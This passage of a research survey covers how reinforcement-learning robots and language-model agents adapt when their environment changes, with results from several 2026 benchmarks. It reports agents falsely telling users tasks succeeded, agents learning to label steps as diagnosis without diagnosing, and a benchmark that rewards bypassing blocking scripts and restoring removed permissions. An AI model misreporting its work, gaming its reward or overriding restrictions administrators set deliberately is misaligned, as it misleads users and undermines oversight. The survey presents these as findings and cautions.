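| Gravity doubled, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motor strength halved, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motor strength halved, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The agent that discarded data and the agent that restarted its model ended with similar results, but the restarted agent did worse at first because it had to relearn how its body moves. The agent that continued training never recovered. In these comparisons, the researcher triggered each response at the moment of the change. When gravity doubled and the agent's own detector triggered the response instead, it detected the change 200 to 1,000 frames late, but discarding data still helped.

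When gravity increased by only half, the order reversed. The agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900, roughly its original level, while the agent that discarded its old data, most of which was still useful, levelled off at about 716.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain this trade-off with a simple estimate. Suppose an agent estimates one quantity, such as the effect of a valve, from N old observations and n new ones. The noise in each has variance σ², and the change has moved the true value by M. The estimate is most accurate if the old data get the weight

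β = (σ² ÷ n) ÷ (M² + σ² ÷ N + σ² ÷ n).

In the tank example, the agent has 9,500 old records and 20 new ones, and the noise variance is 1. If the refit has changed the valve's effect by 4 bar, from a 2-bar fall to a 2-bar rise, the old records should get a combined weight of 0.3 per cent. If wear has changed it by 0.1 bar, they should get 83 per cent. An agent that samples its memory at random gives them 99.8 per cent in both cases.

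The value of old data also depends on whether the old dynamics will return. Yang and colleagues tested this with the same walker, comparing an agent that trained on its whole memory with one that used only the newest 10,000 transitions. They also tried a memory that keeps a varied selection of past experience. The table shows the average return over the 90,000 frames after the change, in five runs.

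| Change | Whole memory | Newest 10,000 | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength halved and restored in turn | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Using only recent data helped after the permanent changes but hurt when the original dynamics kept recurring. It also reduced the agent's return by about a fifth when nothing changed. The varied selection did at least as well as the whole memory in every row except the last. But on a second simulated body, it was less effective than recent data after damage, and it still did worse than the whole memory when the dynamics recurred.

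The size of the change mattered here too. In a separate set of runs, recent data raised the return by 68 when motor strength fell to 50 per cent but lowered it by 154 when strength fell to 60 per cent. The benefit also varied with the learning algorithm. Discarding old data after damage made almost no difference with TD-MPC2, another model-based learner, because the agent that kept everything still scored about 800. When the dynamics recurred, discarding data hurt TD-MPC2 as well.

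Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of obsolete records by giving less weight to transitions that the model predicted badly. After the permanent loss of motor strength, the return was 163, no better than with the whole memory. This is probably because a model trained on the old dynamics makes its largest errors on the new transitions, so the method gives less weight to the data the agent needs.

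They also built a selector that chooses between memories by estimating, from the robot's movements, how large a change was and how well a record's age indicates that it is obsolete. The underlying detector found every permanent halving of motor strength one episode after it happened, but the selector chose the better memory in only three of the five runs with this change, and in 19 of 24 runs overall. It made each choice in hindsight, from a complete record of the run, and the researchers set its thresholds using the same simulated walker they tested it on.

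### Retraining triggered by prediction error

The robot agent in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* automatically starts retraining when its errors in predicting either observations or rewards differ from their running average by more than three standard deviations. It resumes DreamerV3's ordinary training, using only experience from after the change, and stops when the reward, the prediction errors and three internal training signals have all settled.

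| Robot and change | Time until behaviour stabilised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker, gear ratio of one joint halved | Under 10,000 steps (2 simulated minutes) | Slightly less reward than before, with occasional trips |
| Simulated four-legged robot, one hind leg limited to a third of its speed | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) | Stable walking |
| Model car, moved from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) | Reward as high as in simulation after some 40,000 steps |
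| The same car with socks on its rear wheels | About 10,000 steps | Slower driving that avoids skids |

The first two rows are averages over ten and nine runs, and the car results come from a single sequence. In another run with the four-legged robot, the signals never settled and adaptation failed. The experiments did not include an agent that kept its old data, so they show that this kind of retraining can work on a physical machine, but not that discarding the old data was the best choice. The researchers discarded it because they assumed that anything the robot has learned may become false.

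The socks on the car's rear wheels barely raised the average observation error, but the car's predictions of its own rotation became much worse. This pattern suggests that the rear wheels have lost their grip, which makes a car spin. The agent does not use this information. It retrains the whole model in the same way whatever has changed, so it does not need to choose between explanations, but it also cannot report that the tyres are slipping.

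### When better prediction does not improve planning

An agent chooses the actions that produce its training data, so retraining can leave important mistakes uncorrected. The agent can predict the results of its usual actions perfectly and still be wrong about an untried action that would work better.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, therefore add a second term to the training objective. Their agents receive an image of a goal, plan five actions ahead with a pretrained world model, carry out one action and plan again, up to 30 times. After each action, the agent adjusts the model to reduce

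prediction error + α × planning cost.

The planning cost sums the model's predicted distance from the goal over the steps of each candidate action sequence, then averages these sums across the planner's candidates. Reducing it makes the model's predictions more optimistic, with outcomes closer to the goal. The weight on this cost, α, grows during the task, so early updates depend mainly on prediction error. After each task, the model returns to its original parameters.

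The researchers compared this method with a frozen model and with AdaJEPA, an existing method that only reduces prediction error. The shifts included blurred or darkened images, recoloured objects, new shapes, and altered mass or damping. Across eight combinations of model, task and type of shift, AdaJEPA raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points over the frozen model, and the optimistic objective raised it by 13.5. The table shows some of the success rates.

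| Task and conditions | Frozen model | Prediction only | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object, no shift | 68.4% | 81.6% | 91.6% |
| Pushing an object, corrupted images | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Reaching, corrupted images | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| Pushing objects of new shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Maze, altered mass or damping | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Moving between two rooms, corrupted images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |

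The optimistic agents solved more tasks than the prediction-only agents but were not consistently better at predicting the outcomes of their own actions. In one diagnostic test on the reaching task, their model was more accurate about a successful route they had never taken. When the researchers reversed the sign of the planning term, making the model pessimistic, the agents succeeded less often than the prediction-only agents in both tasks tested.

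These results support the claim that better prediction does not always lead to better planning. They are weaker evidence about dynamics shifts, since only the maze experiments changed what actions do. In those experiments, the optimistic method gained 3.6 points over a frozen model that already did well. The object-pushing results also suggest that much of the gain has little to do with shifts, because the same model gained 23 points with no shift and 26 with corrupted images.

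Optimism departs from both minimal change and the most plausible explanation, because it favours a model partly for predicting success. The researchers argue that an optimistic plan either reaches the goal or produces a failure that corrects the model. This is a reasonable approach when a failed push only means one more attempt. With the refitted tank valve, the planning term would favour parameters under which opening the valve still lowers the pressure, and each failed attempt that corrected the model would also raise the pressure in the tank.

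### Several models, or one that adapts quickly

An agent that expects old conditions to return can keep a separate model for each. The paper on self-adapting robots describes an early method in which da Silva and colleagues gave an agent a set of predictors, each with its own policy. The agent uses the predictor that currently fits best, and creates a new one when none is accurate enough. It keeps what it learned about earlier conditions, but has to learn each new condition from scratch. The restarted walker also had to learn from scratch, but had no stored model to return to.

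Keeping several models brings an agent closer to weighing explanations, because it can treat each model as a hypothesis about the current conditions and that model's prediction errors as evidence. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several expert networks and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted best. Each expert also has two corrections based on its errors. The fast one loses half its effect in about three steps, while the slow one accumulates and persists. A brief knock to a robot arm should mostly affect the fast correction, whereas an unexpectedly heavy load should affect both. The expert networks themselves stay fixed, so a brief disturbance can't damage them.

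In simulation, this method's prediction errors over several steps were 16 to 34 per cent lower than those of the strongest of ten alternatives. The comparison tested only prediction, so by Mete and colleagues' argument it doesn't show that a robot would act better with this method.

Other researchers represent the possible conditions causally. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) describes a world model made of several causal graphs, with a hidden state that determines which one applies. The agent intervenes to find out what triggers each graph. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a shift as an intervention on a causal model. Its agent maintains probabilities over both the state of the world and the shift that may have occurred. Such an agent could assign probability to both the open inlet and the refitted valve and plan for both,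 provided its designer had included the refit among the possible shifts.

Meta-learning takes a different approach and trains a model to be easy to retrain. *MetaKoopman* (2026) states the objective for vehicles that meet varying road surfaces, slopes and loads. Training searches for initial parameters θ and an adaptation procedure A that minimise the average of

L(D_test, θ′), where θ′ = A(D_train, θ).

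Here D_train is a little data from one set of conditions, θ′ is the model after adapting to D_train, and L is the error on further data from the same conditions. *MetaPusher* (2026) describes two well-known examples. MAML learns initial parameters that need only a few gradient steps, and GrBAL applies the idea to a dynamics model that it updates from the latest transitions.

Adaptation can be faster still if the agent adjusts fewer parameters. The method in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) keeps a set of learned functions fixed and re-estimates only the coefficients that combine them, as often as the controller runs. On a wheeled robot, it adapted faster and more effectively than MAML, though the robot moved at moderate speeds, where differences in terrain matter less.

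The conditions in the training set act much like a prior. A meta-learned model of the tank trained on hundreds of worn valves might recognise wear from two or three readings. If none of the valves in its training had ever fed the tank, it could mistake a valve that does for an extremely worn one.

### What robust behaviour implies about an agent's model

None of these training methods requires the world model to be causally correct. But *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts, its policy contains the information in an approximate causal model of its environment. The approximation becomes exact as the decisions become optimal.

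The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Imagine a forecaster who bets on whether the pressure in a tank will be high, without seeing the gauge. The forecaster knows that, with probability p, somebody will force the pressure to be high, and that otherwise somebody will open the valve. If opening the valve leaves the pressure high with probability q, the better bet is "high" whenever

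p + (1 − p) × q > 0.5.

Suppose the forecaster switches from "low" to "high" when p passes 4/9. Solving for q gives 0.1, so anyone watching the bets can tell that the forecaster believes opening the valve leaves a 10 per cent chance of high pressure. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points determine the whole causal graph and its probabilities, for every variable that affects the agent's success.

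The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, as with a forecast or a diagnosis. This excludes the tank agent, although Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases.
- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions, which alter one variable without regard to the others, and it does so for all the relevant variables.
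- The agent knows which shift has occurred and gets no chance to retrain.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, and those probabilities are not so finely balanced that some causes never affect expected success.

If the agent's decisions are further from optimal, weak causal links may be impossible to recover. The conclusion also holds when the agent doesn't know the shift, because coping with an unknown shift is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

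Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after any change to the mechanisms if it knows what the change was. An agent facing a surprising outcome lacks that knowledge. With a correct model of the original tank, it can choose well if it is told about the refit, but it cannot learn of the refit from the model alone.

The theorem also doesn't cover the retrained walkers, which recovered by gathering new data. An agent with a poor causal model can adapt this way, but it has to observe failures first. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a conclusion similar to the theorem's for agents that can achieve many goals in one environment, but shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning the environment's transition probabilities.

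### Risks during relearning

An agent that is retraining its model collects data by acting on the model that has just failed. The toy car hit the track boundary before it learned to drive on the real track, and the researchers acknowledge that reinforcement learners have to repeat a mistake several times before they stop making it. An adaptation period of 10,000 steps is short for a toy car, but the tank agent could burst the tank in the first ten steps.

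The policy adds a further risk because DreamerV3 trains it on the world model's imagined experience. Early in retraining, the model may be accurate just for what the agent has recently done, and the policy can settle on behaviour that works only in imagination. The training signals may then look stable until the agent tries something new and the errors return. The robot agent therefore waits for several signals to stabilise, and keeps moving while it waits.

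Discarding old data can also remove the agent's knowledge of rare dangers. If an agent's only records of dangerously high pressure date from before the refit, clearing its memory may make it gradually forget what happens at such pressures, as DreamerV2 forgot the rewards outside its zone. None of the rules for choosing data accounts for the harm of forgetting a particular record.

Most of these harms would not show up in the experiments' results, which are average returns, success rates and prediction errors. An agent that falls twenty times and then walks well can have the same average return as one that walks cautiously throughout. The paper on self-adapting robots suggests adding a supervisory controller that blocks dangerous actions, and stopping adaptation early where experimenting is risky. A damaged inspection robot in a factory might learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait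 for a mechanic, whereas a rover stuck on another planet would have to keep trying.

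## How language-model agents respond when their environment has changed

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or calling a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. Unlike the retrained robots, it usually has fixed parameters, so it loses whatever it learns from a surprise unless that is recorded outside them.

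### Where the agent keeps its causal model

If a language-model agent looked after the tank, its beliefs about the relief valve could come from several places:

- Trained expectations: the model has read about many relief valves and expects any of them to lower the pressure. Nothing that happens in a session changes this.
- Session text: the conversation contains the task, the agent's actions and their results. A line recording that the pressure rose affects later choices only if the model takes account of it.
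- An external store: some agents save notes, past tool calls or explicit rules and load them into later sessions.

A language-model agent keeps most of what it learns as prose, in the session or in an editable memory. *Schema* (2026) proposes that the agent instead write the environment's mechanisms as programs and check them against its history.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that models sometimes answer with an outdated value even when the text also contains the current one. In open-source models, the researchers could still recover the current value from the model's internal activity, but the model's attention favoured the old value.

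Agents also correct their notes unevenly. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory placed it in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the location but kept the false belief about the pot, and later got the location wrong again. Nothing forces an agent's notes to be consistent, whereas an AGM agent that accepted the observation would have had to drop both false beliefs.

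### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested what agents do when something they relied on stops being true. In their tasks, the agent types commands to a Linux computer and a program checks the result. A successful run may depend on a directory being writable or a command behaving normally, although the instructions mention neither. The researchers built a pipeline called AGNI that finds such an assumption and breaks it:

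1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 lists what the attempts relied on. This covers what the agent could observe, which tools it had, what it was allowed to do and how commands behaved.
3. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would each break an assumption, and builds them into the environment. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.
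4. AGNI checks that the original reference solution now fails and that an adapted one succeeds.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve adapting to the change, and no attempt may cheat.

One task requires the agent to start a server in the background, which agents normally do with the command nohup. AGNI added a script that intercepts nohup and blocks the launch, though the server still starts if nohup isn't used. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server directly. In another, the same model kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

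The researchers tested seven models, with five attempts at each version of each task. The table shows success rates on the first test set, which has 140 pairs of original and changed tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
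| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

Average success also fell on two other test sets, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on one and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on the other. Success on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its success rate on the changed tasks was over 12 percentage points lower than theirs.

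AGNI keeps only changes that make the original solution fail, so these falls do not show how often an ordinary software update would disrupt an agent. The selection also puts GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage because the changes target its own strategies, but at an advantage because every changed task must be one it can solve. The other models used the altered component in more than 90 per cent of their runs, so the changes were relevant to them too.

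### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

An agent may fail a changed task because it does not know what changed, or because it knows but cannot work around the change. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues repeated the first test set with instructions that stated the exact change but gave no advice on how to respond. This recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of the lost success, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across the models, so most of the loss came from having to discover the change.

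To discover a change, an agent must notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. GPT-5.5 labeled each step of every run on the changed tasks. An agent counts as having noticed the change if it treats the evidence as unexpected, and as having diagnosed it if it identifies the altered condition well enough to guide a fix. It counts as having revised its strategy if a different method gets past the obstacle.

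| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 detected changes equally often. When GPT-5.5 detected a change, it almost always found the cause, so most of its failures probably came from runs in which it detected nothing. Grok-4.20 failed to find the cause in almost a third of the runs in which it detected a problem. It also repeated failed approaches more often, in 40.7 per cent of runs compared with 9.8 per cent for GPT-5.5.

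The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning turned off. Raising the effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and had the smallest fall of all seven models, so effort can't be the whole explanation.

Agents that found a way past the obstacle were more likely to finish the task if they had also diagnosed the change. Grok-4.20 succeeded 64 per cent of the time with a diagnosis and 20 per cent without one, while GPT-5.5 succeeded 96 per cent of the time with a diagnosis and 68 per cent without. Part of this difference may arise because some changes are both easier to diagnose and easier to fix.

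*RoboDx* (2026) suggests that when agents fail to diagnose a fault, they lack knowledge of how the system would behave under each possible fault. Four models, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and GPT 6.1, received the same observations of a malfunctioning simulated robot and had to name the cause. They were right on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also received the behaviour that each possible fault would produce in the simulator, they were right on 89 to 94.

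In terms of Bayes' rule, the models had the observation and the hypotheses but not the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the observation under each hypothesis. Asking Opus to predict the effects of each fault itself hardly helped, raising its correct answers from 38 to 40. When the models chose their own tests, Opus gave 52 wrong answers, and in 46 of these cases it had collected enough evidence to identify the true cause.

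### Hidden rules that change without notice

In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the main sign that the environment has changed is that the agent's decisions start to earn less, whereas a Linux computer often reports an error. The agent sees cases described by several numbers, such as readings from a factory, and chooses one of four actions of increasing strength for each one. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Before each batch of scored cases, the agent may invent test cases and see what every action would earn.

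The rule changes partway through, unannounced. A new factor replaces one of the relevant factors, and another factor's effect reverses, so that a high value now favours weaker action instead of stronger, or vice versa.

The table shows results for eight models. Calibrated accuracy is 0 for random choices and 100 per cent for perfect ones. Change recognition compares the actual changes to the rule with those implied by the agent's descriptions of it before and after.

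| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Test cases per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 |

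No model reached 70 per cent accuracy. Six had learned enough of the original rule for their accuracy to fall when it changed, and it dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, their accuracy was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

Keeping the rule fixed raised average accuracy by 6.2 points. Letting agents see their past scored cases, which the benchmark normally hides, raised it by 9.4 points. Part of the benchmark's difficulty therefore comes from hiding this history, which many deployed agents can consult. Requiring agents to run more test cases raised the number per episode from 33.9 to 53.8, but average accuracy fell by 2 points, probably because agents chose uninformative tests. The researchers did not measure this directly.

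In 36.3 per cent of eligible episodes, the agent described the rule in exactly the same way just before the change and at the end. The figure for GPT-6 Luna was 65.6 per cent. Some of these agents may have noticed their earnings fall without finding out why, but their descriptions of the rule would not show this.

Reversed effects were especially hard to recognise. Agents identified the old and new factors but missed the reversal in 17.7 per cent of episodes, and recognised the reversal but not the factors in only 4.1 per cent. However, reversals are scored more strictly, because the agent must get the direction of the effect right both before and after the change. The refitted tank valve is an example of a reversed effect.

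### Evidence that agents see and ignore

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. On two benchmarks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, it was a command described in the help text as returning the full solution. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and fine-tuned versions of Command A Reasoning.

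| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

An agent might reasonably avoid such a file as a trap or a form of cheating. To check for this, the researchers had a language model read the reasoning that followed each ignored discovery. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion. Usually the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution. Agents used the solution when the researchers put it in the task prompt, so they could understand it.

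More reasoning helped agents use the solutions they saw. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used 18 per cent of them at low reasoning effort and 46 per cent at high effort. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool had the opposite effect on SWE-Bench Verified, perhaps because they started editing without looking around first.

These agents noticed far less than those in AGNI. An agent has to pay some attention to an obstacle that stops its plan, but it can ignore an unexpected file. Agents may likewise miss the first signs that their environment has changed, because those signs may not interrupt their work.

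*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) studies changes that cause no error. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field to "guests", and the tool definition given to the agent shows the new name, but the agent still writes "attendees" for the next meeting. The service accepts the request and stores a meeting without participants, and the agent tells the user that everything is arranged.

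The study compared agents that had used the current version of a tool, agents that had used a different version, and agents new to the tool. The six models were Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

| Agent's experience | Success with incomplete documentation | Success with complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| Current version | 100% | 100% |
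| Another version | 23% | 26–49% |

Agents with out-of-date experience did worse than agents with none, much as old transitions in a replay memory can mislead a retrained world model. The experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6 per cent of runs. When the documentation was complete, they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. Telling them that there had been an update barely helped. AGNI's agents benefited much more from being told, but they learned exactly what had changed and had no habit from earlier in the session to overcome. Checking the stored result after each request worked, but it took more than twice as many model calls.

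Agents can also fail after they have begun to adapt. Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, created 227 tasks in which conditions change while the agent is working, for example when ticket prices shift halfway through a booking. The best model, Claude-4.6-Opus, completed 35.39 per cent. By comparing successful and failed runs, the researchers identified three types of failure:

- Acting on an outdated state: the agent continues its original plan, for example by repeatedly trying a route that is now blocked.
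- Misdiagnosing the change: the agent treats a regulatory restriction as a technical fault and tries to repair it.
- Not checking the new plan: the agent reallocates some resources and stops, although they don't cover the full demand.

### Training on changed environments

Ordinary training on terminal tasks improved agents but did not make them much more adaptable. Singh and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using the same number of tasks in each comparison. They then asked it to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

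| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half changed, based on different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half changed, each paired with its original | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Paired tasks, labels added only at test time | 61.3% | 32.6% |
| Paired tasks, labels throughout training | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Training on changed environments more than doubled success on new changed tasks, and labelling added another 8 points, but the gap between original and changed tasks was still 26 points. The benefit transferred only weakly to a harder set of tasks, where paired training raised success on changed versions from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

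The researchers also tried rewarding agents that responded to a failure with a step labelled as diagnosis or revision and then a new fix. Agents given this reward used the labels far more often after failures, but an agent can learn to label a step "diagnose" without diagnosing anything. These agents' success on changed tasks fell to 25.1 per cent, and the share of commands that failed rose from 17 to 41 per cent.

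Hui and colleagues instead edited their model's training examples. They removed blind retries and added steps in which the agent diagnoses a change, refreshes its view of the situation and checks the final result. Training on the edited examples raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on STT-Arena from 10.6 to 25.1 per cent. Training on the unedited examples raised it to 23.1 per cent and produced a model that needed more than twice as many tool calls.

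Some attempts at training have failed. Engländer and colleagues tried three methods, including removing files during a run and putting them back, and none made agents more likely to use unexpected solutions.

### An external store of testable rules

Training can prepare an agent for change in general, but it can't tell the agent what has happened to a particular valve. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, leave the language model unchanged and give the agent an external store of rules about its current environment. Each rule has the form

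C ∧ A ⇒ Y,

meaning that if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will follow. This is a causal law, but the agent writes it from its own experience and keeps the evidence for and against it. The researchers explain the process with an agent that is making a compound and believes it to be stable up to 120 °C:

1. The agent predicts the result of its action. It expects the compound to survive heating to 100 °C, but the compound decomposes.
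2. It records rival hypotheses. The temperature, the heating time or the vessel may be responsible.
3. It gathers evidence, either from ordinary work or from an experiment whose result could change a decision. Before an experiment, it fixes what would count for and against the hypothesis.
4. It accepts a hypothesis as a rule only after enough support from different episodes, objects and tests. The surprise that suggested the hypothesis is never enough by itself.
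5. It uses accepted rules to correct its predictions and plans wherever their conditions hold. If a plan based on a rule succeeds, this does not count as new support for the rule.
6. When a counterexample appears, it narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, it stops using the rule until it finds more. It retires the rule once repeated counterexamples have left no support.

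Like OLED, the agent learns more slowly because it waits for enough evidence before it trusts a rule.

An experiment in a grid world with a locked door and three keys tested whether the agent could replace an obsolete rule. Only the blue key opened the door for the first 20 episodes, and then, without any announcement, only the green key opened it for the next 20. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, as did a comparison agent that could not apply learned rules.

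| Version of the task | No learned rules, before and after the switch | EvoBelief, before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0%, 0% | 61.7%, 95.0% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push | 1.7%, 0% | 78.3%, 81.7% |
| Easier control | 48.3%, 50.0% | 83.3%, 78.3% |

After the switch, the blue-key rule failed, so the agent retired it and ran further experiments, which led to a green-key rule. FoolMeTwice would have had trouble with this change because it requires a new law to fit all its old observations. The researchers used the layouts in the first two rows during development. On new layouts, EvoBelief solved 69.6 per cent of episodes and the comparison agent solved 1.3 per cent. Without active experiments, EvoBelief did no better than the comparison agent.

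The rules also helped in environments that stayed the same. On a set of household tasks, they raised the success rate from 42.5 to 66.4 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8 to 76.1 per cent with GPT-5.4.

All these environments were simulations in which trying the wrong key wasted only a few moves. Each experiment on the refitted relief valve, however, could add pressure to the tank. Wang, Yuan and colleagues say that harmful or irreversible experiments would need explicit risk limits or human approval. When effects involve chance, the agent would also need statistical tests instead of a fixed number of supporting cases.

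### Completing the task is not the same as acting safely

The main scores in these studies measure whether an agent finished its task or chose the action with the highest reward, not whether it responded to the change safely. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may complete a task by taking harmful actions or violating operational constraints.

Some of AGNI's changes could reward unsafe behaviour. In one example, a directory becomes read-only, and the researchers count restoring write access as a valid adaptation. In the server task, a script blocks a command and the successful agent bypasses it. Nobody had a reason for these restrictions in the test, but an administrator might impose the same ones deliberately. AGNI's checks exclude agents that cheat the grader, but not agents that override a restriction they should have respected. An agent trained on such tasks could learn to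 bypass every restriction it meets.

Completion rates can also obscure poor performance on the tasks an agent completes. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested agents in a grid game with hidden rules, spreading hazards and unannounced changes in the agent's own abilities. Scores included penalties for touching hazards. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 38 per cent of games and GPT-5 mini 30 per cent, but Gemini 3 Pro averaged −22.3 in the games it won, compared with −2.2 for GPT-5 mini.

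The tests are narrow in other ways. AGNI normally makes one change to a short task, whereas a real update may change several things at once. It tested GPT-5.5 but not the GPT-6 models that appear in AdaExploreBench, so its success rates may understate what newer agents can do. Every changed task in AGNI can still be solved, so an agent never gains by stopping. STT-Arena does include impossible tasks, where the agent should tell the user that the task cannot be done. Its specially trained model handled 61 per cent of these correctly, up from 10 per cent before training.

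An agent that meets an unexplained error may do damage while looking for a way around it, or it may ask a human what has changed. AGNI's success rate would not show whether an agent had caused damage, and its agents had no human to ask.

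## Acting before the cause of a surprise is known

An agent often has to act before it has found the cause of a surprise. To choose an action, it must consider both which explanation it believes and how much harm each action would do if that explanation were wrong. Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore take very different risks.

### Payoffs for the tank

After the first rise in pressure, the tank agent gives 19 per cent to its original beliefs, 41 per cent to an open inlet and 39 per cent to a refitted relief valve that feeds the tank. Suppose it has now shut the inlet and has three options:

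- Open: opening the relief valve further gains 1, unless somebody has refitted the valve, in which case the agent loses 20.
- Hold: shutting the relief valve as well and waiting costs 0.5 in lost production.
- Test: from the holding position, opening the relief valve slightly costs 0.1. As in the earlier test, the probability of another rise is 0.95 with a refitted valve and 0.01 otherwise. If the pressure rises, the agent holds. If it doesn't, the agent opens the valve further.

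| Option | Average payoff, valve as designed | Average payoff, valve refitted | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | −20 | −7.24 |
| Hold | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Test, then decide | 0.885 | −1.575 | −0.08 |

The expected payoff is the average of the two middle columns, weighted by the agent's probabilities, 0.607 and 0.393. Testing a refitted valve has an average payoff of −1.575 because the test misses the refit 5 per cent of the time, and the agent then opens the valve and loses 20.

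An agent that acts only on its top explanation assumes that the inlet was open, expects to gain 1 and opens the valve, but the expected value of opening it is −7.24. The agent correctly ranks the open inlet as the most probable cause, but it errs by treating a probability of 41 per cent as certainty.

If p is the probability of a refit, opening has an expected payoff of

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p.

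This is worse than the −0.5 from holding whenever p is above 7.1 per cent (1.5 ÷ 21). So an agent that is 90 per cent sure its valve works as designed should still hold rather than open it.

Testing has an expected payoff of 0.885 − 2.46p, which makes it the best option when p is between 0.6 and 56 per cent. The agent's original estimate of a 2 per cent chance of a refit was therefore enough to justify a test. Below 0.6 per cent, opening is better. Above 56 per cent, holding is better, because the test is unlikely to lead to a safe opening and might miss a refit.

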